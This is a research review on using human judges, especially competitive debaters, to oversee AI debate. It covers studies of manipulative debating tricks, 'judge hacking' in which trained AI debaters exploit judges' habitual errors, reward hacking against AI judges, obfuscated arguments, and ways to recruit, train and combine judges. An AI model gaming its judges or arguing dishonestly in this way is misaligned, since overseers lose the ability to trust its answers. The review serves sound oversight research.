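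How the judge uses the list of 25 unanswered claims matters more than having it. If the judge treats them all as conceded, the first debater benefits from writing more than anyone could answer. The judge could instead ask which of the first debater's claims would change the verdict if they were false. Perhaps only three would, such as one about cracks in a main support, and the second debater may have answered all three. Debaters know that speed and volume can be tactics, so they may be quicker to ask this question, but they may also be quicker to count unanswered claims.

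Even good notes don't show which claims are false. A debater who couldn't look anything up would have much the same difficulty as Hackenburg's participants, except on subjects they already knew about. The AI systems' lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0). This is only a hint that knowledge protects people, because it compares two kinds of persuader and doesn't measure how well people resist either.

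Experiments on AI debate usually limit the length of each turn, which would solve much of the problem for any judge. But even the limited AI was as persuasive as champion debaters who had been practising against it, so a judge in a short debate should still expect a dishonest AI to argue about as well as a champion debater.

### Recognising manipulation

Liu and colleagues tested persuasive tricks in debates between two AI debaters. One accused the real culprit in a detective story, and the other accused an innocent suspect. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to add unnecessary length, technical jargon, logical fallacies or anchoring, in which a debater keeps interpreting the case through the facts it presented first. They recruited 369 judges online, and each judge read one debate.

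The rewriting moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, with a margin of error of about 6 points. Extra length had the largest estimated effect, at 11.1 points, but the study had too few judges to establish the effect of any single technique. The average may overstate the techniques' usual effect, because the researchers kept only rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges.

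The most encouraging result for debaters is that judges who correctly identified the manipulated side voted for it less often, 48% of the time compared with 63% for the other judges. Only 30% of judges identified it correctly, but people who have studied fallacies and used rhetorical tricks themselves might be better at spotting manipulation.

However, judges answered the question about manipulation after giving their verdict, so those who had already decided against one side may have been readier to call it biased. Resisting manipulation is also different from finding the truth. In this experiment, the manipulated side accused the real culprit about half the time, and in those cases a judge who ruled against it because of its jargon would have picked the wrong suspect.

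Liu and colleagues do not compare judges by debating experience in their main results. But among judges who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Physical evidence may have been more useful in these stories. Still, the gap suggests that a judge might gain more from looking for decisive evidence than from looking for tricks.

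There is also a little evidence on how experienced debate coaches rate AI arguments. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepDebater, which writes complete policy debate cases using more than three million pieces of evidence from real tournaments. Five coaches, each with over ten years' experience, rated three "advantages" (arguments that a plan would do good) written by the system and three written by people, without knowing which were which.

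| Average rating out of 5 | DeepDebater | Human writers |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 4.32 | 3.65 |
| Factual accuracy | 4.45 | 3.98 |
| Faithfulness to the quoted source | 4.81 | 4.05 |

The coaches may have been right to prefer the AI's work, but they rated factual accuracy by their own judgment, and Roush and colleagues did not report a separate check of the facts. The ratings therefore can't show whether polished writing made the claims seem more accurate. The coaches could probably judge faithfulness more reliably, since they could compare each summary with the quotation below it. The same skill is useful for judging AI debates about a hidden text. Because the results cover only six arguments, they are weak evidence about AI arguments in general.

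DeepDebater also won 85% of 20 simulated rounds against human-written cases. An AI system judged those rounds, so the figure doesn't show whether human judges would have been persuaded. The AI judge often praised the quality and amount of DeepDebater's evidence.

### Judge hacking

AI debaters can learn in training to exploit a judge's recurring errors, which researchers call judge hacking. This makes a judge's predictable habits much more harmful in training than in a single debate.

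Suppose a judge is wrong 60% of the time when a liar uses a certain style of argument, and 10% of the time otherwise. Before training, liars use that style in 5% of debates, so the judge's error rate is 0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 10%, or 12.5%. Training rewards the style because it wins, and eventually liars use it in 90% of debates. The same judge's error rate is then 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 10%, or 55%.

A second judge might be wrong 20% of the time, whatever the style. In an initial test, this judge would look worse than the first, with 80% accuracy against 87.5%. After the debaters were trained, the second judge would still be right 80% of the time, but the first would be right only 45% of the time. A recruiter who tested both judges only against untrained debaters would therefore have chosen the first, who does worse against trained ones.

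Some judging errors are harder to exploit because debaters can't control what causes them. In Liu's experiment, judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The order was fixed for each of the four stories, so differences between the stories may explain some of that gap. Debaters can learn to change the length, tone and vocabulary of their arguments, but they can't learn to exploit the speaking order if the organisers set it.

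*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), by Voudouris, Witte and Akata, argues on theoretical grounds that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, according to Carro and colleagues. It also argues that a judge's average accuracy matters less than their accuracy on the worst claims a debater could find. A judge who is reliable on 95% of claims might therefore be unsafe if training steers the debaters towards the other 5%. Irving included the limits of human judgement in a 2025 list of research areas in cognitive science.

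So far, most experiments on judge hacking have used AI judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained AI systems on maths problems with known answers, using an AI judge's scores as the reward. When a system answered without an opponent, the judge's scores kept rising while the system's accuracy peaked and then fell. Training with debate reduced the problem. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) found that training a model against its own judgements can make wrong answers more convincing.

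Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Extra rounds of debate helped this judge more than they had helped the stronger one. But its assessments grew shorter during training, and they noted that it could be superficial and easily swayed. They suggested that how quickly a judge gets worse during training may matter more than how good it is at the start.

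Carro and colleagues report that when Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters with a weaker AI judge, accuracy on maths problems went up, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Training can therefore still improve accuracy when debaters exploit the judge, at least in maths. It is less clear whether this holds for human judges or for questions without checkable answers.

These findings bear on debaters because people who learn to judge in the same circuit probably share some habits, and those habits are unusually well documented in judging manuals and adjudicators' published preferences. DeepDebater was designed to match the format that policy debate judges expect, so an AI system doesn't need to discover all of these conventions by trial and error. Other groups of judges have shared habits too, and none of this work tested whether debaters' habits are easier to exploit.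 But a recruiter worried about judge hacking should be more concerned about how predictable debaters are as a group than about how often any one of them is wrong.

### Arguments too large to check

Even a judge with no bad habits would misjudge some arguments. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes experiments at OpenAI in the second half of 2019 in which people debated confusing physics problems. One problem was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. (It doesn't.) The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

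In Barnes and colleagues' early debates, people could write whatever they liked. These debates did not work reliably, even with very smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Liars avoided questions and drew attention away from the weak parts of their arguments, and judges struggled to remember which objections had been answered. Good debating notes might have helped the judges remember, but the researchers instead changed the rules so that each round focused on one disputed claim and debaters could quote their opponents' inconsistent answers.

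The new rules still could not deal with obfuscated arguments, because the honest debater might know the conclusion was wrong without knowing where the flaw was. In the prime-number example, Bob could catch Alice because he knew the true count for each half and could tell which of her figures was false. If he knew only that her total was wrong, he would have to guess which half contained the error at every division.

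Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps, one of which is false, and Bob picks a step to challenge by halving the argument ten times. If he guesses each time, he has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false step, so he will almost always challenge a true one, as he would if the whole argument were sound. A judge who started out thinking there was a 50% chance that the argument was flawed should still put that chance at 49.98% after Bob's challenge fails. The debate has given the judge almost no information, and no amount of skill at evaluating arguments can make up for that.

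Barnes and colleagues' rules at the time assumed that an argument was correct if the opponent could not show a flaw in it. Tournaments treat dropped arguments in much the same way, but when an argument is too large to check, this assumption lets a dishonest debater win. Rejecting every such argument would also reject sound ones. The best a judge can do is report a confidence near 50%, which a debater's instinct to pick a winner might make harder.

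A better protocol might help judges. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed one in which one AI, the prover, divides a problem into simpler claims and another, the estimator, says how likely each claim is to be true. The estimator can then express doubt about an argument without finding the exact flaw. Guan and Hou ran the first full trial of this protocol with AI systems and reported in *When Debate Fails* that the incentives went wrong even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory. A better judge would probably not have helped, because the fault they describe is in what the protocol rewards.

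## Recruiting, training and combining human judges

Researchers have tested only a few ways to recruit human judges for AI debates, train them and combine their verdicts. Other methods are plausible because they worked in similar tasks, such as forecasting, and the rest are untested.

### Whom to recruit

An exploratory analysis by Liu and colleagues comes closest to testing whether hiring debaters as judges would help. Judges who reported more experience judging or participating in debates were no more accurate, and their experience did not reliably protect them from manipulated arguments. Judges with moderate judging experience seemed to side with the manipulated argument more often than those with little or a lot, but this could be due to chance.

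This is only weak evidence against hiring debaters. The judges rated their own debating experience, so a high rating might mean a few classroom debates rather than years of tournaments, and nobody matched the experienced judges with similar inexperienced ones. The judges were also right only about 52% of the time overall, and when nearly everyone is close to guessing, even a real skill may not produce a measurable difference in accuracy.

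Recruiting debaters would at least be practical. In *Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (2026), 120 current and former debaters from internationally competitive universities, with an average of 3.8 years' experience, rated AI-written debates on qualities such as clarity and how human the speeches seemed. They did not have to work out which side was right, so their ratings can't show how accurate they would have been as judges.

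Domain experts are most useful when a debate depends on a fact they know, as with the physicist and the half-life of tritium. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) suggests that such knowledge mattered in an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a language model did better than either people or the model alone. On factual exam questions, people who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to be right. They may have talked longer about harder questions, but the pattern also fits people giving their own answer when they knew it and accepting the model's when they didn't. The paper notes that this advantage shrinks as models come to know more.

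Expertise also doesn't guarantee good judgement. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* notes that expertise seems to reduce bias, but expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts. Hiring experts as judges could therefore plausibly work for debates they can partly check, but it is untested for questions that no expert could answer alone, which are the ones that most need debate.

Screening all applicants on questions with known answers is plausible too, because past accuracy predicted later accuracy among forecasters. But the main AI debate experiments did not select judges by accuracy and then test them on new debates. Khan and colleagues selected their judges without using the correct answers and did not compare them with the nine people they dropped, so it is unclear how much the selection helped. They also found that judges differed less in accuracy in debate than in consultancy,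 so a screening test for debate judges would have smaller differences to detect.

### How long a screening test needs to be

Suppose a candidate would be right in 84% of debates in the long run, the average at NYU. After *n* questions, the 95% margin of error on the candidate's score is about

1.96 × √(0.84 × 0.16 / *n*)

That is 16 percentage points after 20 questions and 7 after 100. A score of 70% on the 20-question test would not be unusual for this candidate.

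The margin matters most when a recruiter has to choose between people. Suppose one candidate has a true accuracy of 79% and another 90%, roughly the difference between a fairly weak and a fairly strong judge at NYU. On a 20-question test, the weaker candidate would outscore the stronger one about 11% of the time and tie another 11%. On a 100-question test, they would outscore the stronger one only about 1% of the time.

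The best scorers on a short test will also look better than they are, because high scores reflect good luck as well as ability, so recruiters should discount them. Suppose candidates average 84% and their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5.5 points, about the spread at NYU. On a 20-question test, the variation due to luck has a standard deviation of 8.2 points. Ability accounts for 5.5² / (5.5² + 8.2²), or 31%, of the variance in scores. A candidate who scores 95% is 11 points above average, but the best estimate of their true accuracy is about 3 points above average, or 87%. With 100 questions, ability accounts for 69% of the variance and the estimate rises to 92%.

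A recruiter could save money by giving everyone 20 questions, giving the better half 100 new ones, and counting only the second score. Everyone should judge the same debates, since some are much harder than others. Liu and colleagues used four detective stories, and the accuracy of judges who explained their verdicts ranged from 29% to 72% depending on the story. The debaters who argue for the wrong answer should also have practised winning debates. Otherwise the test could favour judges who are vulnerable to judge hacking.

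### What training might improve

Training judges can prevent only some wrong verdicts. Khan and colleagues found that in the debates their judges got wrong, the judge had been inattentive in 25%, relied on a mistaken intuition in 5%, clicked the wrong answer in 4% and reasoned badly in 2%. Even if no debate involved two of these mistakes, preventing all of them would have lowered the error rate only from 12% to about 8%. In 67% of the wrong verdicts, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations.

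Calibration practice could plausibly improve judges. According to *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, brief training in probability still improved people's forecasts one or two years later. But debate judges may find calibration harder to learn. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the software showed judges the score they would get for their current probabilities if each answer were right, but they were still overconfident when they felt most sure.

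A developer could adjust the confidence that judges report instead of training the judges to report it more accurately. If judges are right in 88% of the debates where they report at least 95% confidence, the developer can treat those reports as 88% confidence. The developer would need to update this adjustment as the AI debaters changed, because judges might be right less often at the same reported confidence if the debaters became better at lying.

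Immediate feedback probably helps judges, but the NYU experiment didn't test this because every judge received feedback. Liu and colleagues gave each judge one short practice debate and then explained the right answer. Their judges still did little better than chance, so one example is evidently not enough. To measure the effect of feedback, researchers could show the correct answers to a randomly chosen half of the judges and then test everyone on new debates.

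Argument mapping means drawing a diagram that links each claim to the claims it supports or undermines. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* listed it in 2019 as a possible way to train judges, but neither the NYU group nor Khan and colleagues compared judges who used it with judges who didn't. It might be particularly useful for debaters, because the notes they take at tournaments show which claims went unanswered, and a map would also show whether the conclusion depends on those claims.

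An experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that warning judges about manipulation may not help. Judges who said they were familiar with a technique sided with the debater using it just as often as other judges did. Judges who correctly identified the manipulated side were no more accurate, at 52% compared with 51% for the rest. Judges also reported noticing biased arguing in 55% of manipulated debates and 49% of unmanipulated ones, so a warning might make them suspicious of honest debaters too. None of these judges received a warning beforehand, so its effect is still untested.

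Recchia and colleagues came closer to testing a warning by telling participants that the AI system GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always. In one study, participants became more confident in its answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. In another, reading arguments for both answers made people more accurate when the AI was wrong, but not overall. Everyone received the warning, so the studies can't show whether participants would have done even worse without it.

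Another untested idea, suggested by Liu and colleagues, is to give judges a checklist. Judges could assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before reaching a verdict, much as tournament adjudicators use scoring criteria. But a side can score well on such criteria and still be wrong. When the researchers prepared their debates, an AI model scored both sides using criteria adapted from a tournament, and they kept only debates in which each side scored at least 27 out of 30. One side in each of these debates was accusing an innocent suspect. For a checklist to be useful, judges would have to assess which answer the evidence supports, as well as how well each side argued.

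### Tournament habits and simple rules

Debaters may need to unlearn some habits before they judge AI debates. The table lists suggested replacements, all untested. Some would probably help other judges too.

| Tournament habit | What to do in an AI debate |
|---|---|
| Treating an unanswered claim as conceded | Ask about the claim if the verdict depends on it |
| Setting aside personal knowledge | Use it, and ask both debaters about anything that conflicts with it |
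| Leaving every objection to the debaters | Raise an objection that the opponent missed |
| Siding with whoever won the main dispute | Check whether the answer depends on that dispute |
| Rewarding clear structure | Look for the fact or quotation that would settle the question |
| Always picking a winner | Report a probability, even if it is 50% |
| Deciding as a panel by consensus | Record each judge's verdict before any discussion |

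Organisers can build some rules into the software so that judges don't have to remember them. Michael and colleagues propose requiring another round after the first and whenever the judge changes their mind, because stopping early contributed to as many as a third of the wrong verdicts at NYU. For example, if a judge moved from 70% confidence in one answer to 80% in the other, the software would keep the debate open until both debaters had replied to the judge's new reasoning.

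This rule is plausible, but nobody at NYU tried it. Khan and colleagues fixed their debates at three rounds partly to stop judges from ending them too early, but they did not test whether the fixed length helped their human judges.

### Combining verdicts

If three judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. This is the probability that all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) plus the probability that exactly two are right (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441). If the judges always make the same errors, the majority vote is right only 70% of the time, and the developer gains no accuracy by paying for two extra judges.

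A panel drawn from one debating circuit could fall between these extremes. Suppose its three members all tend to treat unanswered claims as conceded, and the liar exploits this habit in half of all debates. Each judge is right 45% of the time in those debates and 95% of the time in the others, which is still 70% overall. A majority vote is now right in 43% of the first group and 99% of the second, or 71% overall.

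Adding more judges from the same circuit would make this panel worse. With 25 of them, the majority would be right in only about 31% of the debates that exploit the habit, but in nearly all of the others. The average, 65%, is lower than a single judge's accuracy. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* makes the same point, that majority voting can amplify slightly bad judgement as well as slightly good judgement.

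Mixing the panel solves the problem in this example. If one debater sits with two people who don't share the habit and are right 70% of the time whether or not a debate exploits it, the panel is right in 68% of the debates that exploit the habit and 89% of the others. The average is 78.4% again, so including one debater on a panel may be a good choice even if using three would be a bad one.

The figures for the circuit are invented, and real adjudicators disagree too often to share all their errors. But even a few shared errors could cause trouble, because AI debaters would learn during training to exploit them more often.

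Experiments with AI judges show that a panel helps little when its members make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which one AI judge was confidently wrong. In 82 of them, the median verdict of three other AI judges was the same wrong answer. A panel's median verdict did not reliably beat the best single judge on any of seven sets of ratings.

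Carro and colleagues found much the same when they built panels from copies of one AI model and gave most members the same false belief. Voting preserved the majority's error, and panels of seven were not reliably better than panels of three. Discussing the debate raised the accuracy of seven-member panels of different models from 58% to 64%, while panels of identical models went from 51% to 48%. The varied panels also had different invented personal backgrounds, so it is unclear which kind of variety mattered. Whether a mix of human backgrounds would also help is untested.

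Some direct evidence from human judges supports voting, though the majority of a panel was right only slightly more often than individuals were. There is less reason to make a panel reach a consensus, as British Parliamentary adjudicators try to do. When Carro and colleagues required three AI judges to reach one, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Most of the drop came from panels where the majority had started with a true belief, whose accuracy fell from 93% to 82%. Human groups who discussed a debate without having to agree became neither better nor worse at judging. Collecting independent verdicts is cheaper than requiring consensus and, on this evidence, at least as accurate.

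Some shared errors come from the debate's format, so changing the judges would not remove them. The advantage of speaking first in the experiment by Liu and colleagues may be one example. If speaking order caused that advantage and three judges voted independently, the majority would be right 69% of the time when the truthful side spoke first, compared with 63% for a single judge. When the truthful side spoke second, the majority would be right only 37% of the time, compared with 41% for a single judge. The average would be 53%, barely better than a single judge's 52%. Having both debaters write at the same time would be more useful. Organisers should also hide each speech until both are ready, as the NYU group did, because liars often took longer to write theirs and the delay could give them away.

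### A direct test of debaters as judges

To find out whether debating experience helps, researchers could have competitors, adjudicators and similar non-debaters judge the same AI debates. They should match the groups on age, education and reading scores, and pay them equally. Competitors and adjudicators would be difficult to separate, since 87 of the 120 debaters in *Value-Rich, Differently Organized* had done both. Researchers could instead record how much each person had competed and adjudicated, and how often they had won, and estimate the effects separately.

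The false arguments need to be strong, or all three groups may do well simply because the arguments are easy to reject. The AI debaters could practise against people from each group, or draft each argument many times and submit the most persuasive version. Some of the AI debaters arguing the false side should exploit tournament habits, for instance by making more claims than an honest opponent has space to answer. Some questions should be about texts hidden from the judges, with verified quotations, and others about factual claims the judges cannot check. A few questions would not be enough, because one unusually hard story could decide the result.

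All three groups would first judge a set of debates without feedback, then receive the same training on questions with known answers and judge a new set. Half of each group should judge the two sets in the opposite order, so that a difference in difficulty isn't mistaken for an effect of training. The first results would show whom to hire if there is no time for training, and the second whether the groups still differ after it. Researchers should also compare the groups' calibration and their accuracy on the debates each group found hardest, because AI debaters would learn to exploit weaknesses in either.

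The study would have to be large. Suppose one group is right 84% of the time and another 90%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% threshold, researchers need

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.84 × 0.16 + 0.90 × 0.10) / 0.06²

or about 490 judgements per group. With only 92 per group, the number of judges in the main debate experiment by Carro and colleagues, the chance would be about 23%.

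This calculation assumes that every judgement comes from a different person. In practice each judge would probably decide several debates. The judges recruited by Rahman and colleagues decided an average of 8.8 each. Researchers learn less about a group from ten judgements by one person than from ten by different people, because someone who judges one debate well tends to judge others well. To allow for this, researchers multiply the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of judgements per person and *ρ* is the correlation between one person's results. The spread at NYU suggests a *ρ* of about 0.02. If each person judged ten debates, a group would then need about 590 judgements from 59 people. If *ρ* were 0.05, it would need about 710 from 71 people.

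Comparing all three groups with one another would raise these numbers by about a third if researchers used a stricter threshold to avoid false positives. Detecting a 6-point change in the gap between two groups after training would take about twice as many judgements at each stage, because the estimate depends on four accuracy figures instead of two. Even the basic version, with 59 people per group judging ten debates before training and ten after, would need 3,540 judgements from 177 people. Of those people, 118 would be debaters, about as many as *Value-Rich, Differently Organized* recruited.
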